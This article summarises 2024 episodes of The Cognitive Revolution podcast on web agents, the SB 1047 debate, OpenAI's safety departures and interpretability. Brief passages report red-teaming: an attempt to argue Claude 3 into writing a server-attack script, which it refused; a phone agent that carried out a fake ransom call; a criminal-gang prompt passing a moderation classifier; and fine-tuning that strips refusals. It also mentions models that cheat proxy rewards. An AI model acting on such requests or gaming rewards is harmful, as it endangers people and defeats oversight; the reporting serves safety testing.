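# The Cognitive Revolution podcast in 2024: new models, SB 1047, OpenAI's o1 and US-China competition

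## The podcast, its host, and its coverage of new models and agents

*The Cognitive Revolution* is an interview podcast about artificial intelligence hosted by Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur in Detroit. Erik Torenberg, whose podcast network Turpentine carries the show, appears as co-host in the spoken opening. In 2024 its subjects included new language models, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions, for example in a web browser), the fight over the California AI bill SB 1047, departures from OpenAI, OpenAI's o1 models, and competition between the United States and China.

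Episodes often run an hour and a half and sometimes more than two hours. Labenz records an introduction with his own view of the guest's work, and the conversation breaks for advertisements. Sponsors in 2024 included Oracle, Shopify, NetSuite and Brave. The show also releases "emergency pods", which are recorded and released within days of a news event, and cross-posts, which were first made by another podcast. Guests included company founders, research teams and people who work on policy. In January 2024, Labenz interviewed the founder of an agent startup and announced coming episodes with the organiser of a contest to trick language models and with a group that designs proteins. The policy guests debated issues such as SB 1047.

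Labenz described his career in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Case for Cautious AI Optimism, from the Consistently Candid podcast*, a June 2024 cross-post in which Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse interviews him. He had founded Waymark, a company that makes video advertisements for small businesses. OpenAI's GPT-2 could not write usable scripts for the advertisements, but GPT-3 could at least give customers a starting point, and Labenz abruptly turned the company towards AI. He then handed the chief executive's job to a friend and moved to research and development, where he saw script writing, image selection and synthetic speech improve at once on roughly the same underlying architecture. In 2022 he joined the GPT-4 red team, a group of outside testers who looked for harmful or unwanted behaviour before release. After two months he told OpenAI that the model was safe to deploy only because its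 power was limited, and that the company did not control it well enough to launch a much stronger one. He now calls himself an "AI scout", someone who tries to follow the whole field, though he admits that nobody can really do this any longer.

He labels his outlook adoption accelerationist and hyperscaling pauser (the machine-made transcript has "causer"). He wants far more people to use existing models. His favourite example is AI doctors. He also thinks developers should pause before increasing the computing power behind their models another tenfold or hundredfold. In June 2024 he thought one more round of scaling would probably be fine, and expected to favour a pause after that. Asked for the probability of catastrophe, he gives 10 to 90%, with more of the weight at the lower end. He offers the range as an expression of "radical uncertainty", though it is so wide that almost no event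 could count against it. He concludes only that a 10% chance of disaster is enough to worry about and a 10% chance of survival is enough to work for.

Much of Labenz's hope came from Claude 3, the family of models that Anthropic released in March 2024. Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Labenz tried to use the first two aims to argue it out of the third. He asked for a script to knock out a server that Myanmar's military junta was using to persecute people, sometimes posing as one of the victims, and argued the point at length. Claude would concede that its position was not fully coherent but still refuse. Labenz concluded that Claude 3 was "more ethical than your average person", and that early writers on AI risk had been wrong to expect machines that could not grasp human values. Hastings-Woodhouse pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best known of those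 writers, says the worry was always whether an AI would care about our values, not whether it would understand them. Labenz granted that what the models care about "remains very unclear". Claude's refusals were evidence of how it behaves, and he was looking for evidence of what it cares about from interpretability, research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations.

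### Gemini, GPT-4, Claude and Sora

Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI announced its video model Sora on the same day in February 2024. Labenz discussed both with Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly AI newsletter, in the episode *OpenAI Sora, Google Gemini, and Meta with Zvi Mowshowitz*.

Google had given Mowshowitz early access to Gemini Advanced, then its strongest public model, and within a couple of weeks it had replaced GPT-4 as the model he opened first. He tested it with questions he would have asked anyway rather than with riddles. While reading a technical paper, he asked it a question every paragraph or two and found that its answers were well suited to what he did and did not already understand, whereas GPT-4 could be "pretty dense". Connected to his email, it correctly listed everyone who had accepted an invitation to a party, but in one chat it gave him three different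 travel times from Berkeley to San Francisco airport. He used Claude mostly for long documents.

Labenz was giving the same tasks to Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 and comparing the results. On a small contract negotiation, he liked Claude best because it proposed actual terms, while the other two told him which considerations were important. On a job description based on raw notes from several calls, Gemini came closest to something he would hand over. These were only spot checks, as he said himself. Mowshowitz sensibly attributed the difference between himself and Labenz to what they ask for. He mostly asks questions that have a right answer, while Labenz was asking for drafts, where it is useful to have several attempts.

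They disagreed more sharply about whether GPT-4 had improved since its release. Labenz pointed to lower prices, a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and a higher rank on a leaderboard where users choose between two anonymous answers. Mowshowitz thought such leaderboards rewarded the hedged, bullet-pointed style he had come to dislike. He believed companies had added features for a year without improving what he called core intelligence.

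Labenz and Mowshowitz disagreed about how much physics Sora had learned. OpenAI said in its announcement that object permanence, the persistence of things that pass out of view, had emerged with scale and without explicit training. Labenz believed this. He reasoned from language models, which seem to learn surface associations early in training and later form more abstract representations alongside them. A falling ball follows a simple quadratic rule and appears in a great many videos, so he was willing to bet that researchers who looked hard enough inside Sora would find something like that rule. Mowshowitz agreed that Sora had picked up some very basic principles, but thought most of the realism came from examples and rules of thumb, much as a person can catch a ball without doing any mathematics. He also noted that glass broke very strangely in Sora's videos.

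Labenz and Mowshowitz did agree on what would count as evidence that Sora had learned physical laws. Labenz would start Sora from a still image of a man holding up a giant boulder and see whether the boulder crushed him. Mowshowitz wanted to test scenes whose true outcome is counterintuitive, or settings that the training videos would hardly cover. For example, he would tell the model that a scene is on the moon and see whether a thrown object follows the path that one-sixth gravity requires. Neither man had access to Sora, so they had only the videos OpenAI had chosen to publish, which cannot show whether the model had learned a law or had only seen a lot of similar footage.

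### How MultiOn's web agent works

Div Garg left a doctorate at Stanford to found MultiOn, a startup whose agent operates websites for its users. By November 2023, more than 30,000 people were on its waiting list, according to Amazon (2024), whose Alexa Fund had invested in the company. Garg appeared on the show three times, and in the last interview Labenz disclosed that he also had a very small investment in MultiOn.

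Garg gave the clearest description of the machinery on his first visit, in July 2023, in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Copilot Revolution with Div Garg of MULTI·ON*. The agent was then an extension to the Chrome browser, so it worked inside accounts where the user had already logged in. It ran in a loop:

1. A representation module takes the page's underlying code, and in the newer version a screenshot as well, and boils them down to a compact text in which each button or field has an identifier.
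2. A planner, at that time GPT-4, receives this text together with the user's request, writes out a short line of reasoning and picks the next sub-task.
3. An action module expresses the step in a small command language of MultiOn's own. Software can check such commands for errors and signs of malicious activity before it turns them into clicks and keystrokes.
4. The agent reads the changed page and goes round again. A separate critic model, still experimental in 2023, judges whether the task is complete, and before a purchase the agent asks the user to confirm.

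Labenz had used MultiOn's agent that morning to try to add a colleague to a code repository. The agent found the right person in the search results but failed to select him, which it had to do before it could press "invite". Labenz clicked the name himself, and the agent continued after it next read the page. MultiOn planned to record such corrections and train on them, so that a user's help would improve later attempts.

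When Garg returned to The Cognitive Revolution in January 2024 for *The Quest for Autonomous Web Agents with Div Garg*, the planner still used GPT-4 for some work, but much of the rest ran on open models that MultiOn had fine-tuned. The agent could now store notes in an external memory and fetch them later. Garg kept the average prompt below 5,000 tokens (word fragments) because he found that models had trouble keeping track of longer ones. He recommended the agent for errands on a single site, such as filling an Amazon basket or ordering the ingredients for spaghetti. The next problem was carrying information from one site to another. Labenz had asked the agent to read his last ten tweets, look up AI news and post something new, and it did. He thought the post was below his usual standard, but none of the 5,000 people it reached questioned where it came from.

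Garg put the cost of each step at no more than 10 cents. A simple errand took fewer than 20 steps and a research task perhaps 100, so the research task would cost at most $10. With MultiOn's own models, he hoped to cut the cost to 2 or 3 cents a step, or $2 or $3 for the research task. Longer tasks are also less reliable. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will finish a 20-step task on only about 36% of attempts. Garg did not trust fixed test sets to measure reliability, since websites change constantly, and his final test was whether a car or a burger actually arrived.

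In the same interview, Labenz explained what worried him about agents. He had just told another company's phone-calling agent to ring his own number, say it had his child and demand a million dollars. The agent made the call, and no safeguard stopped it. Garg advised developers to run OpenAI's moderation classifier on their models' output and to ban harmful acts in the prompt. Labenz answered that one of his prompts, which openly cast the model as part of a criminal gang, had passed that classifier a couple of months earlier. MultiOn had a stronger defence, a check between choosing an action and carrying it out. When Labenz raised the phone agents with Mowshowitz in February, Mowshowitz doubted that pressure on app developers would achieve much, because if 90 apps in 100 refuse to make ransom calls, a criminal can use one of the other ten.

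### Agent Q

The third interview, *The Evolution of AI Agents*, came out on December 3, 2024. By then much of the industry had given up on open-ended agents in favour of fixed workflows, in which a person designs the steps and a model handles the parts that need judgement. MultiOn had moved partway towards this approach. Garg now wanted agents that were very good at one kind of job, such as restaurant bookings, and he cited Agent Q, a research project from earlier that year, as evidence that this was possible.

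Agent Q combines learning with Monte Carlo tree search, the method that helped DeepMind's AlphaGo win at Go. From a given page, the program tries several actions, follows each one onwards, and uses the results to decide which branches to explore further. Garg's reason for using this search is that a model without it tends to learn one narrow path through a website and can't find another when that one fails. Wide exploration produces many complete attempts, or trajectories. The model then trains on both the successful and the failed ones, and the cycle repeats.

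The training step adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which works on pairs of outputs, a preferred one *w* and a rejected one *l*. Write π for the model in training, π₀ for a frozen copy of it from before training, σ for the logistic function and β for a constant. DPO minimises

−log σ( β [ log(π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)) − log(π(*l*)/π₀(*l*)) ] )

The loss falls as the model favours *w* over *l* more strongly than the frozen copy does. Labenz asked how a single judgment on a whole answer can adjust a model that generates text token by token, and Garg's reply did not fully answer this. The log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the update affects every token. Garg said that Agent Q applies the judgment to a whole trajectory of web pages and clicks instead of a single reply.

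The team tested this in a simulated shop, an academic benchmark, and on the live booking site OpenTable. On OpenTable, the starting model, Meta's Llama 3 70B, succeeded less than 20% of the time, GPT-4o a little over 60%, and the full system about 95%. Garg told The Cognitive Revolution that one day of work had brought "almost" a 4.5-fold improvement. A 4.5-fold improvement on less than 20% is less than 90%, so training alone probably does not account for the 95%. Labenz noticed on the chart that the success rate jumped a lot when the tree search was switched on. That would fit a system that also searches while it is doing the task, which takes more time and computing.

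Labenz then asked why, if agents now matched or beat people on such tests, he would still back himself against MultiOn's agent at ordinary errands. He had just tried a development version of its app on tickets for two football games. It understood the request, found the ticket sites and searched them, but then reported trouble finding tickets that were plainly on the screen. He suspected that the sites' defences against bots were partly responsible. Garg answered that benchmarks are narrow, and that his team had trained on each test site separately, which it could not do for every site on the internet. He did see skills carry over between similar sites, such as from one shop to another, and expected that training on enough sites would eventually cover the rest. This is plausible, but the OpenTable result is not evidence for it, because the model had practised on that site. In the DeepLearning.AI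 lesson *building an autonomous web agent*, an agent has similar trouble with a simpler task. It stops partway through signing up for a newsletter, misses a field in the form and needs several prompts from the instructor to finish.

Learning from users had also turned out harder than Garg had hoped in 2023. MultiOn had collected millions of recorded trajectories, but their quality was so uneven that the company had to build filters, and it was turning to paid annotators. On speed and cost, Garg now distinguished between reversible steps, which a small, cheap model can handle, and irreversible ones, such as buying a flight, for which he would accept a 20-minute wait if the extra checking made the result dependable.

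### How the forecasts about agents fared

In the spring of 2023, Labenz predicted that agents would start to work by the end of that year. In January 2024 he told Garg that he had been wrong, which he blamed partly on the slow release of models that could read images. Garg then expected people to begin using agents in everyday life during 2024 to complement human help, but not to replace hired assistants with them until "maybe 2025 or even more". By December Garg was using agents for his own groceries and calendar, but he conceded that the technology had been too immature that year for anyone to build a good product on it. Labenz still did not consider MultiOn a substitute for a human assistant. Garg now predicted an "explosion of applications" in early 2025 and said that within a year people would have something like Jarvis, the butler-like computer in the *Iron Man* films.

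In February 2024, Mowshowitz said he would be surprised if a GPT-5 worthy of the name did not make agents "kinda work", meaning that they would be useful to someone who had learned what they could do, but not fit to run your life. OpenAI released Operator, a browser agent, in January 2025 and GPT-5 that August. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy was still calling agents "slop". Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast recounts that two months later Karpathy was describing them as "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". Mowshowitz's loose standard was met, at least for programming, within months of GPT-5's release. Wiblin wrote in 2026 that evidence of acceleration had continued to accumulate, but that models still struggled with complex real-world tasks.

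Garg's forecast was less accurate in his own field. He spun out a new company, AGI, Inc., as Cerebral Valley reported, and in a later interview with TechTarget he still described agents as expensive to run at scale and often able to automate only part of a complicated job. Agents succeeded first in programming, although in January 2024 Garg had complained that GPT-4's code left people spending all their time on bugs, while Labenz defended it. By December, Garg had given a good reason why code should lead. Programs can be run against tests that return a score, and a model can practise against that score. Shopping on the open web produces no such score, so someone has to build a stand-in, which a model may learn to cheat during training.

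## The debate over California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) to test them and guard against catastrophes. State senator Scott Wiener, then best known for his housing bills, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

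Labenz first covered the bill on May 4 in The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*. His guests were Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill; Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and the bill's first public critic; and Steve Newman, an entrepreneur behind what became Google Docs, who now tries to improve public argument about AI. Five days later, Wiener joined the podcast for *Governing Frontier AI, with CA Senator Scott Wiener, Author of SB 1047* (2024) to discuss subjects including open models, penalties and independent testing. As Labenz later recalled it, Wiener's position was that the bill was meant to minimise risk, not eliminate it. In August, Wiener told Lawfare that he had shown "a real willingness" to make significant changes.

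### The bill in May

The early bill applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and to any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well. Labenz estimated that the largest version of Meta's Llama 3, then in training, would take about 4 × 10²⁵ operations and cost roughly $200 million at retail prices. The harms the bill covered were mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage to things like critical infrastructure.

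A developer with good technical reasons to think a model could not cause such harm could certify this before training and avoid most of the duties. Any other developer had to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) from theft and be able to shut the model down. After training, it had to test the model and could certify it then. If it still could not rule out the danger, it could release the model only with safeguards, such as monitoring users or keeping the weights private.

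The bill also made developers responsible for versions of their models that other people modified. This mattered most to Meta, which publishes its models' weights. Labenz pointed to research in which FAR AI, an earlier guest on the show, found that a little further training, even on harmless conversations, can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests.

### Calvin's case and Ball's

Calvin thought that the next generation of models, though not existing ones, might cause a catastrophe by helping a layperson make a biological weapon, attacking power or water systems, or copying itself out of its developer's control. OpenAI had found that GPT-4 gave at most slight help with bioweapons, and he took this as a reason to keep testing as models grew. The leading companies had already promised to do so, but they were under strong commercial pressure to release quickly, and he did not want the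 public's safety to depend on a voluntary promise. SB 1047 would hold them to it and put newcomers under the same duty.

He agreed that the law should usually target people who misuse a tool, not its maker. His exceptions were nuclear material and gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. Society also places duties on the people who handle these, and he thought the largest AI models belonged among these few exceptions.

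Ball argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, and that the United States has no department for either. He wanted each agency to deal with AI in its own field, through millions of small adjustments. He thought a regulator whose only task is safety would mainly want to avoid blame, and that doctors, lawyers and other protected professions would use it to keep AI out of their work. The bill's proposed Frontier Model Division would also be funded by fees and fines from AI companies, which Ball thought would encourage the industry to capture it and would shield it from annual state budget debates.

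He cited nuclear power as a warning, saying that the country had created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission after major accidents and had then in effect outlawed nuclear energy, whereas AI had not had even one such accident. He had the order wrong, since the commission opened in 1975, four years before the Three Mile Island accident. If anything, the correct order strengthens his argument, because the country did not wait for a disaster to create the regulator. But rising construction costs and weak growth in electricity demand also held back new plants, so the comparison is weaker than he suggested.

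Calvin replied that the division would be nothing like a nuclear regulator, since it could not license models or approve them in advance. It would receive certifications and issue guidance, and the state's attorney general would enforce the law in court. Ball answered that the division could still change the computing threshold, and that agencies tend to grow.

Ball also thought California was doing things in the wrong order. Nobody had good standards for testing these models, so the state would be telling companies to work out the testing themselves and then suing the ones whose answers it disliked. He wanted scientists to develop the standards first, with open models to study. Calvin said he would love to spend five years on that, but feared a bioweapon attack or an attack on infrastructure before then. Ball said no one had made a compelling case for such a deadline, and that society adapts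 as threats appear. Calvin doubted it could adapt fast enough.

They found some common ground on biology. Both men liked a new federal framework that requires government-funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders for known threats. Ball thought this was the right place to intervene, and that regulating models was like "regulating metallurgy rather than missiles". His argument is strong for bioweapons, because somebody has to make a physical object, but much weaker for cyberattacks, where software does the damage. Ball himself put cybercrime first among the dangers when Newman asked whether there was a real problem at all.

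### Casado and the case for regulating uses

By June the state senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, Midha and Harris (2024) told the audience of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) in *California's Senate Bill 1047*. The firm became one of the bill's loudest opponents. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) objected that the bill would make developers liable for what other people did with their models.

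Martin Casado, a general partner at a16z, debated AI regulation with Labenz in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Safety Regulations*. They spent the first hour on how capable AI would become. There is much less to regulate if Casado is right to expect that agents will manage about 80% of tasks and then struggle with the rare cases, as self-driving cars had done through 20 years and nearly $100 billion of investment.

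Casado favours regulating software in cars, aircraft and medical devices. He opposes regulating what he calls computer science primitives, general tools such as databases and, in his view, AI models. He had followed the same debate over the early internet. Although a worm had already disabled computers and defence planners worried that the most connected country would be the most vulnerable, policymakers chose to regulate uses and leave the underlying technology open. Labenz suggested that AI differs because developers train models instead of engineering them, and often don't know what a model can do even when they release it. Casado answered that nobody had understood what the internet would do either.

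Ball complained that the bill's definition of AI would cover almost any software, but its breadth matters little because the main duties fall only on developers of models above the threshold. His better objection was that the threshold measures computing power, not danger. Calvin had defended 10²⁶ only as a marker for the next generation of models, which Ball called a "vibes based argument". A rough marker can still be a simple way to decide which models to test first, though it will miss a small model that turns out to be dangerous.

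Labenz asked whether Meta should bear any responsibility if it published a model that would readily trick people into giving up personal information. Casado said no, unless Meta had trained it for that purpose. He said security researchers had published tools that could break into computers, and the law targeted the criminals who used them. Labenz then brought up the phone-calling agents he had been testing, and said that a company selling an autonomous system should make sure it refuses egregiously criminal requests. Casado called this "totally fair", but then limited the responsibility to products that do nearly all the work of a crime and are mainly used for crime, which would exempt most of the companies Labenz had in mind.

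Casado was content for companies to adopt their own safety policies. He added that many people close to those policies had told him companies adopted them partly to keep regulators away. If so, the voluntary testing he approved of depended partly on the threat of the regulation he opposed, which somewhat supports Calvin's position.

### What changed by August

The panel met again for The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, released on August 24. By then Wiener had accepted many amendments, some at Anthropic's request. The table compares the bill the panel discussed in May with the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the text that went to the governor.

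| | May | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of it |
| State body | New Frontier Model Division | Existing Government Operations Agency, with a new Board of Frontier Models |
| Statements to the state | Under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance to the attorney general; the official summary mentions no perjury penalty |
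| Safety plan | Largely private | Public, with redactions for safety, trade secrets and confidential information |
| Outside audit | Not required | Every year from 2026 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing |
| Fine-tuned versions | No clear limit on the first developer's responsibility | A new developer takes over above $10 million and at 3 × 10²⁵ operations or more |

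Most of what the panel said about the amendments matches the final text. However, the text creates a board to oversee frontier models, which Labenz told listeners had been "entirely removed". From 2027, the Government Operations Agency could reset the computing thresholds by regulation with the board's approval, which is close to the power Ball had worried about in May. The agency could not lower the dollar thresholds, which would rise with inflation. This addressed another of Ball's complaints, that cheaper computing would bring smaller and smaller companies under the law. Calvin gave critics on Twitter much of the credit for this change.

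Negligence law already holds companies to a standard of reasonable care. Labenz adopted Mowshowitz's description of the final bill as mainly a transparency bill. This slightly understates its scope, since the final text still required developers to have cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut a model down, and prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

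### Who answers for a fine-tuned model

Suppose that Meta publishes a covered model and a second company fine-tunes it, which means training it further on new data.

If the second company spends $5 million on computing, it does not become a developer under the act, and Meta remains responsible. Meta would not be automatically liable for what the new version did, but it would have to show that it had taken reasonable care, including care over how others might modify its model. Read literally, the act's definition of a "covered model derivative" leaves out the $5 million version, because it includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. That is probably a drafting error, and either way Meta would have duties over harm that its original model materially enabled.

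At $12 million, responsibility would pass to the second company according to the summary on the show. But the final text also requires at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. At Labenz's price of $200 million for 4 × 10²⁵ operations, $12 million buys

(12 / 200) × 4 × 10²⁵ = 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is less than a tenth of what the act requires. Meta would therefore still be responsible. The second company would have to spend about $150 million to take over as developer, and the $10 million figure would hardly matter until computing became some 15 times cheaper or the state lowered the other threshold.

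Labenz's one remaining criticism of the bill was that the $10 million threshold was too high. Few fine-tuning projects cost close to that much, so he thought the rule was unfair to Meta and too easy on companies that build applications, especially those selling agents that act in the real world. His objection is considerably stronger than he made it once the second condition is included.

### The August arguments over liability and timing

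Ball thought the bill was "very much improved" and better than some others before the legislature, but he still opposed it. He did not think the Government Operations Agency, which mostly runs internal services such as personnel and computing, could regulate AI well. For example, its audit rules might require a record of how people used a model, which the publisher of an open model does not have. He also doubted that Texas would accept rules made in Sacramento.

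Ball worried most about a lawsuit after a cyberattack. Investigators might learn that the attacker had used a certain model without learning how much it had helped. An ambitious prosecutor could sue anyway, and one judge's opinion on what counts as "materially enabling" harm could set the standard for the country. Wiener had said the bill's liability was narrower than existing law's. Ball said that nobody knew this, since negligence suits against software makers rarely succeed, and that SB 1047 would make certain a liability that was then only possible.

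Calvin pointed out that the waivers in software licences do not bind third parties, such as a bank that somebody hacks with the software. He also cited the opioid lawsuits against Purdue Pharma as evidence that courts find someone responsible after a large enough disaster, even where earlier suits looked hopeless. Ball's position had shifted since May, when he asked what the bill would add, given that a developer whose model caused a catastrophe would "for sure" face lawsuits of every kind. That claim makes the bill look redundant, while his later one makes it look like a large change, though both can be true because a developer can be sued without losing.

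Newman tried to find the source of the disagreement. Ball said that for him it was how fast AI would improve. If general AI was only a few years away, he said, a simplified federal version of SB 1047 might be enough for those years, but not for longer. He had not yet seen enough evidence to justify the cost. Calvin compared the situation to the discovery of a new virus that might or might not spread. Shutting down society would be a mistake, he said, but starting on a vaccine would be sensible, because by the time everyone could see the danger it would be too late.

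Ball trusted Congress to act once models did something frightening. Calvin feared that Congress would then act quickly and with little public debate, as it had with the Patriot Act. Ball conceded that this was the major trade-off of waiting. Newman was less sure that Congress would act at all, because it had done little after Covid to prepare for the next pandemic.

### Labenz's verdict and his amendments

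Labenz, who has long thought of himself as a libertarian, tentatively supported the bill in May because it aimed at catastrophic risks and left small companies alone. He later leaned toward withdrawing his support because he thought revisions had given the proposed board too much power. In August he told listeners, "If I were the governor, I would sign the bill." His renewed support depended partly on his belief that the board was gone. He also thought it was only prudent to make companies publish their safety plans when they were building unprecedented capabilities. OpenAI opposed the bill in its letter and asked for federal rules, but he was more persuaded by Anthropic's letter, in which the company judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

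Late in the May episode, Labenz had suggested several amendments. The final text included one of them, a limit on the first developer's responsibility for modified versions, but Mowshowitz had proposed the same thing in more detail, so it is hard to say how much the show influenced the change. Labenz also wanted the law to expire after 36 months, and the official summary of the final bill contains no such provision. His simplest idea was a short list of capabilities that no released model could have. Calvin said the drafters had tried to define deceptive and self-replicating systems and found it very hard, and the final text still defines harms by their consequences.

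Labenz also wanted the law to give independent testers access to a model before its release and to let them tell the public what it did. While testing GPT-4 for OpenAI, he had consulted a few people in AI safety about what he was seeing, and OpenAI removed him from the programme when it found out. Calvin liked the proposal but feared that companies would simply hire a consultancy to fill in a checklist. The legislature's version required auditors to check compliance with the act, but not to attack models to see what they would do. It also protected employees who took their concerns to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, but this fell short of the freedom to speak publicly that Labenz wanted.

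### The veto and the laws that followed

Ball ended the August episode by predicting that the legislature would pass the bill and the governor would veto it. The Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to Kris Yotam's wiki page on the act. Newsom vetoed it on September 29 over concerns about which models it covered (Foley & Lardner, 2024). In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. His objection to singling out the largest models resembles Casado's complaint about computing power, but it could equally justify a law that covers more models, which Casado did not want. By December, Casado was saying that he was tired of venture capitalists leading the conversation on regulation,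 according to *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024).

In November, Ball returned to The Cognitive Revolution with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, for *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections* (2024). The two had co-written an article for *TIME*, and on the show they discussed four requirements for frontier developers, centred on public transparency and whistleblower protection. Ball had already praised whistleblower protections in the May debate. He could support these measures while still objecting to SB 1047, because none of them required a new regulator or a new rule about who pays for a catastrophe.

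Wiener's next bill, SB 53, had much the same aims. Newsom signed it in the autumn of 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It leaves out SB 1047's yearly audits, its shutdown requirement and its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. In Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener (2025), in *Scaling Laws*, Wiener discussed what he had learned from the fight over SB 1047.

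New York followed with the RAISE Act, which also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Its author, Assembly member Alex Bores, discussed whistleblower protection and the act's thresholds for critical harm in The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

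## Departures from OpenAI, safety research and the o1 models

Part of Calvin's case for SB 1047 was his doubt that AI companies would keep their voluntary safety promises. Two weeks after he first made that case on the show, a dispute over one such promise broke out at OpenAI.

In July 2023, OpenAI formed its Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. The team's leaders, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in mid-May 2024, six months after Sutskever voted with the board to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. After the resignations, OpenAI dissolved the team and folded its work into other research, according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Sutskever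 said he was confident that OpenAI would build general AI that was "both safe and beneficial".

Leike was much more critical. The forum post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]* collects his public statements. He had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities and wanted the company to put much more effort into preparing for its next models, including their security, monitoring and effects on society. His team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Over the years, he wrote, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

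### The compute promise and the exit terms

Mowshowitz discussed the resignations with Labenz on May 19 in the Cognitive Revolution episode *OpenAI's Safety Team Exodus*. He thought outsiders should now assume that OpenAI was an ordinary fast-growing product company until it showed otherwise. He was most bothered by how OpenAI had handled the team's computing power. TechCrunch had reported, citing someone on the team, that OpenAI often refused requests for even a fraction of the promised 20%.

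Mowshowitz pointed out that the promise was modest to begin with, because it covered 20% of what OpenAI held in 2023 and no share of what it bought later. He expected the company's compute to grow tenfold in two years. If *C* is the amount it held in 2023, the team's share of the larger total would be

0.2*C* / 10*C* = 2%.

This puzzled Labenz. He could imagine Altman arguing that the product and safety teams can each do their own work, but not if the safety team can't get the compute it needs. He guessed that about 5% of OpenAI's compute was at stake, so withholding it would speed up everything else by only about 5%. That seemed to him a very strange reason to let people leave and the story become so big. Mowshowitz answered that compute was probably the last straw. He believed that OpenAI had shut Sutskever out of decisions after the fight over Altman, and that each departure made the remaining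 safety staff trust the company less. Mowshowitz's explanation is plausible, but Leike gave no figures, so his posts don't show how far OpenAI fell short.

Mowshowitz did not think anything terrible was about to happen, since Leike and Sutskever would have said so. He was about 90% sure that GPT-5 would not put humanity's survival at risk, and thought anyone more than 99% sure was crazy. No catastrophe followed GPT-5's release, but that was the most likely outcome whether the chance of safety was 90% or 99%.

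OpenAI's exit agreement, which Vox reporter Kelsey Piper had seen, also came to light that week. It barred former employees from ever criticising the company and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Mowshowitz called this much worse than a ban on working for competitors, because if former staff could lose millions of dollars by speaking, nobody could take their silence as a good sign. He suggested making such terms illegal for AI companies, since whistleblower protection does little for people who have signed away the right to criticise.

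Altman replied to Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and would do it. Mowshowitz thought this was the best possible answer, but said Altman was now "on the hook" for it. Altman addressed the exit terms on May 18, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. His statement did not really answer the complaint, which was that the threat alone kept people quiet. Later that month OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released them from the ban on criticism unless the company had also promised not to criticize them.

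Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had taken over long-term safety, followed him that summer. Sequoia Capital lists both men in a "big exodus" of research talent from OpenAI in 2024. Schulman's appointment had already worried Labenz. In an interview that week with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Schulman had more or less agreed that general AI might arrive in two or three years and admitted he had no robust plan for it.

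### Finding features inside a model

Labenz also interviewed interpretability researchers, who hoped their work would make AI easier to control. David Bau left Google to do this kind of research and now runs a laboratory at Northeastern University. He studies whether a fact is stored in a specific part of a model's network or spread across all of it. In April 2024, he and two of his students described their results in the episode *Opening AI's Black Box*.

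Bau's group looks for where a model stores a fact by corrupting the model's internal activity until it answers wrongly, then restoring one piece at a time to see which piece brings the right answer back. The group can then edit the model at that point. For example, it could make a model treat Michael Jordan as a baseball player, and the change would hold if the question was reworded. A later version of the method could edit up to 10,000 facts at once. Bau's student Koyena Pal found that a model's internal activity at one word also carries information about words it has not yet produced. Eric Todd, another student, studied prompts that give examples of a task without naming it. On more than 40 tasks, a small set of attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words, passed along what the task was.

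In August, Labenz interviewed Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath for The Cognitive Revolution. They had co-founded Goodfire, a company that wants to turn interpretability into a product, and Labenz disclosed a very small investment in it. McGrath explained that a single artificial neuron often responds to unrelated things, such as car wheels and cat ears. A network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap, which works because only a few of them matter at any moment. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that separates them again:

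1. It takes *x*, the list of a few thousand numbers that passes between two layers while the model processes a word.
2. An encoder turns *x* into a much longer list *f*, which may have millions of entries, almost all of them zero.
3. A decoder uses *f* to build *x̂*, an approximation of the original list.
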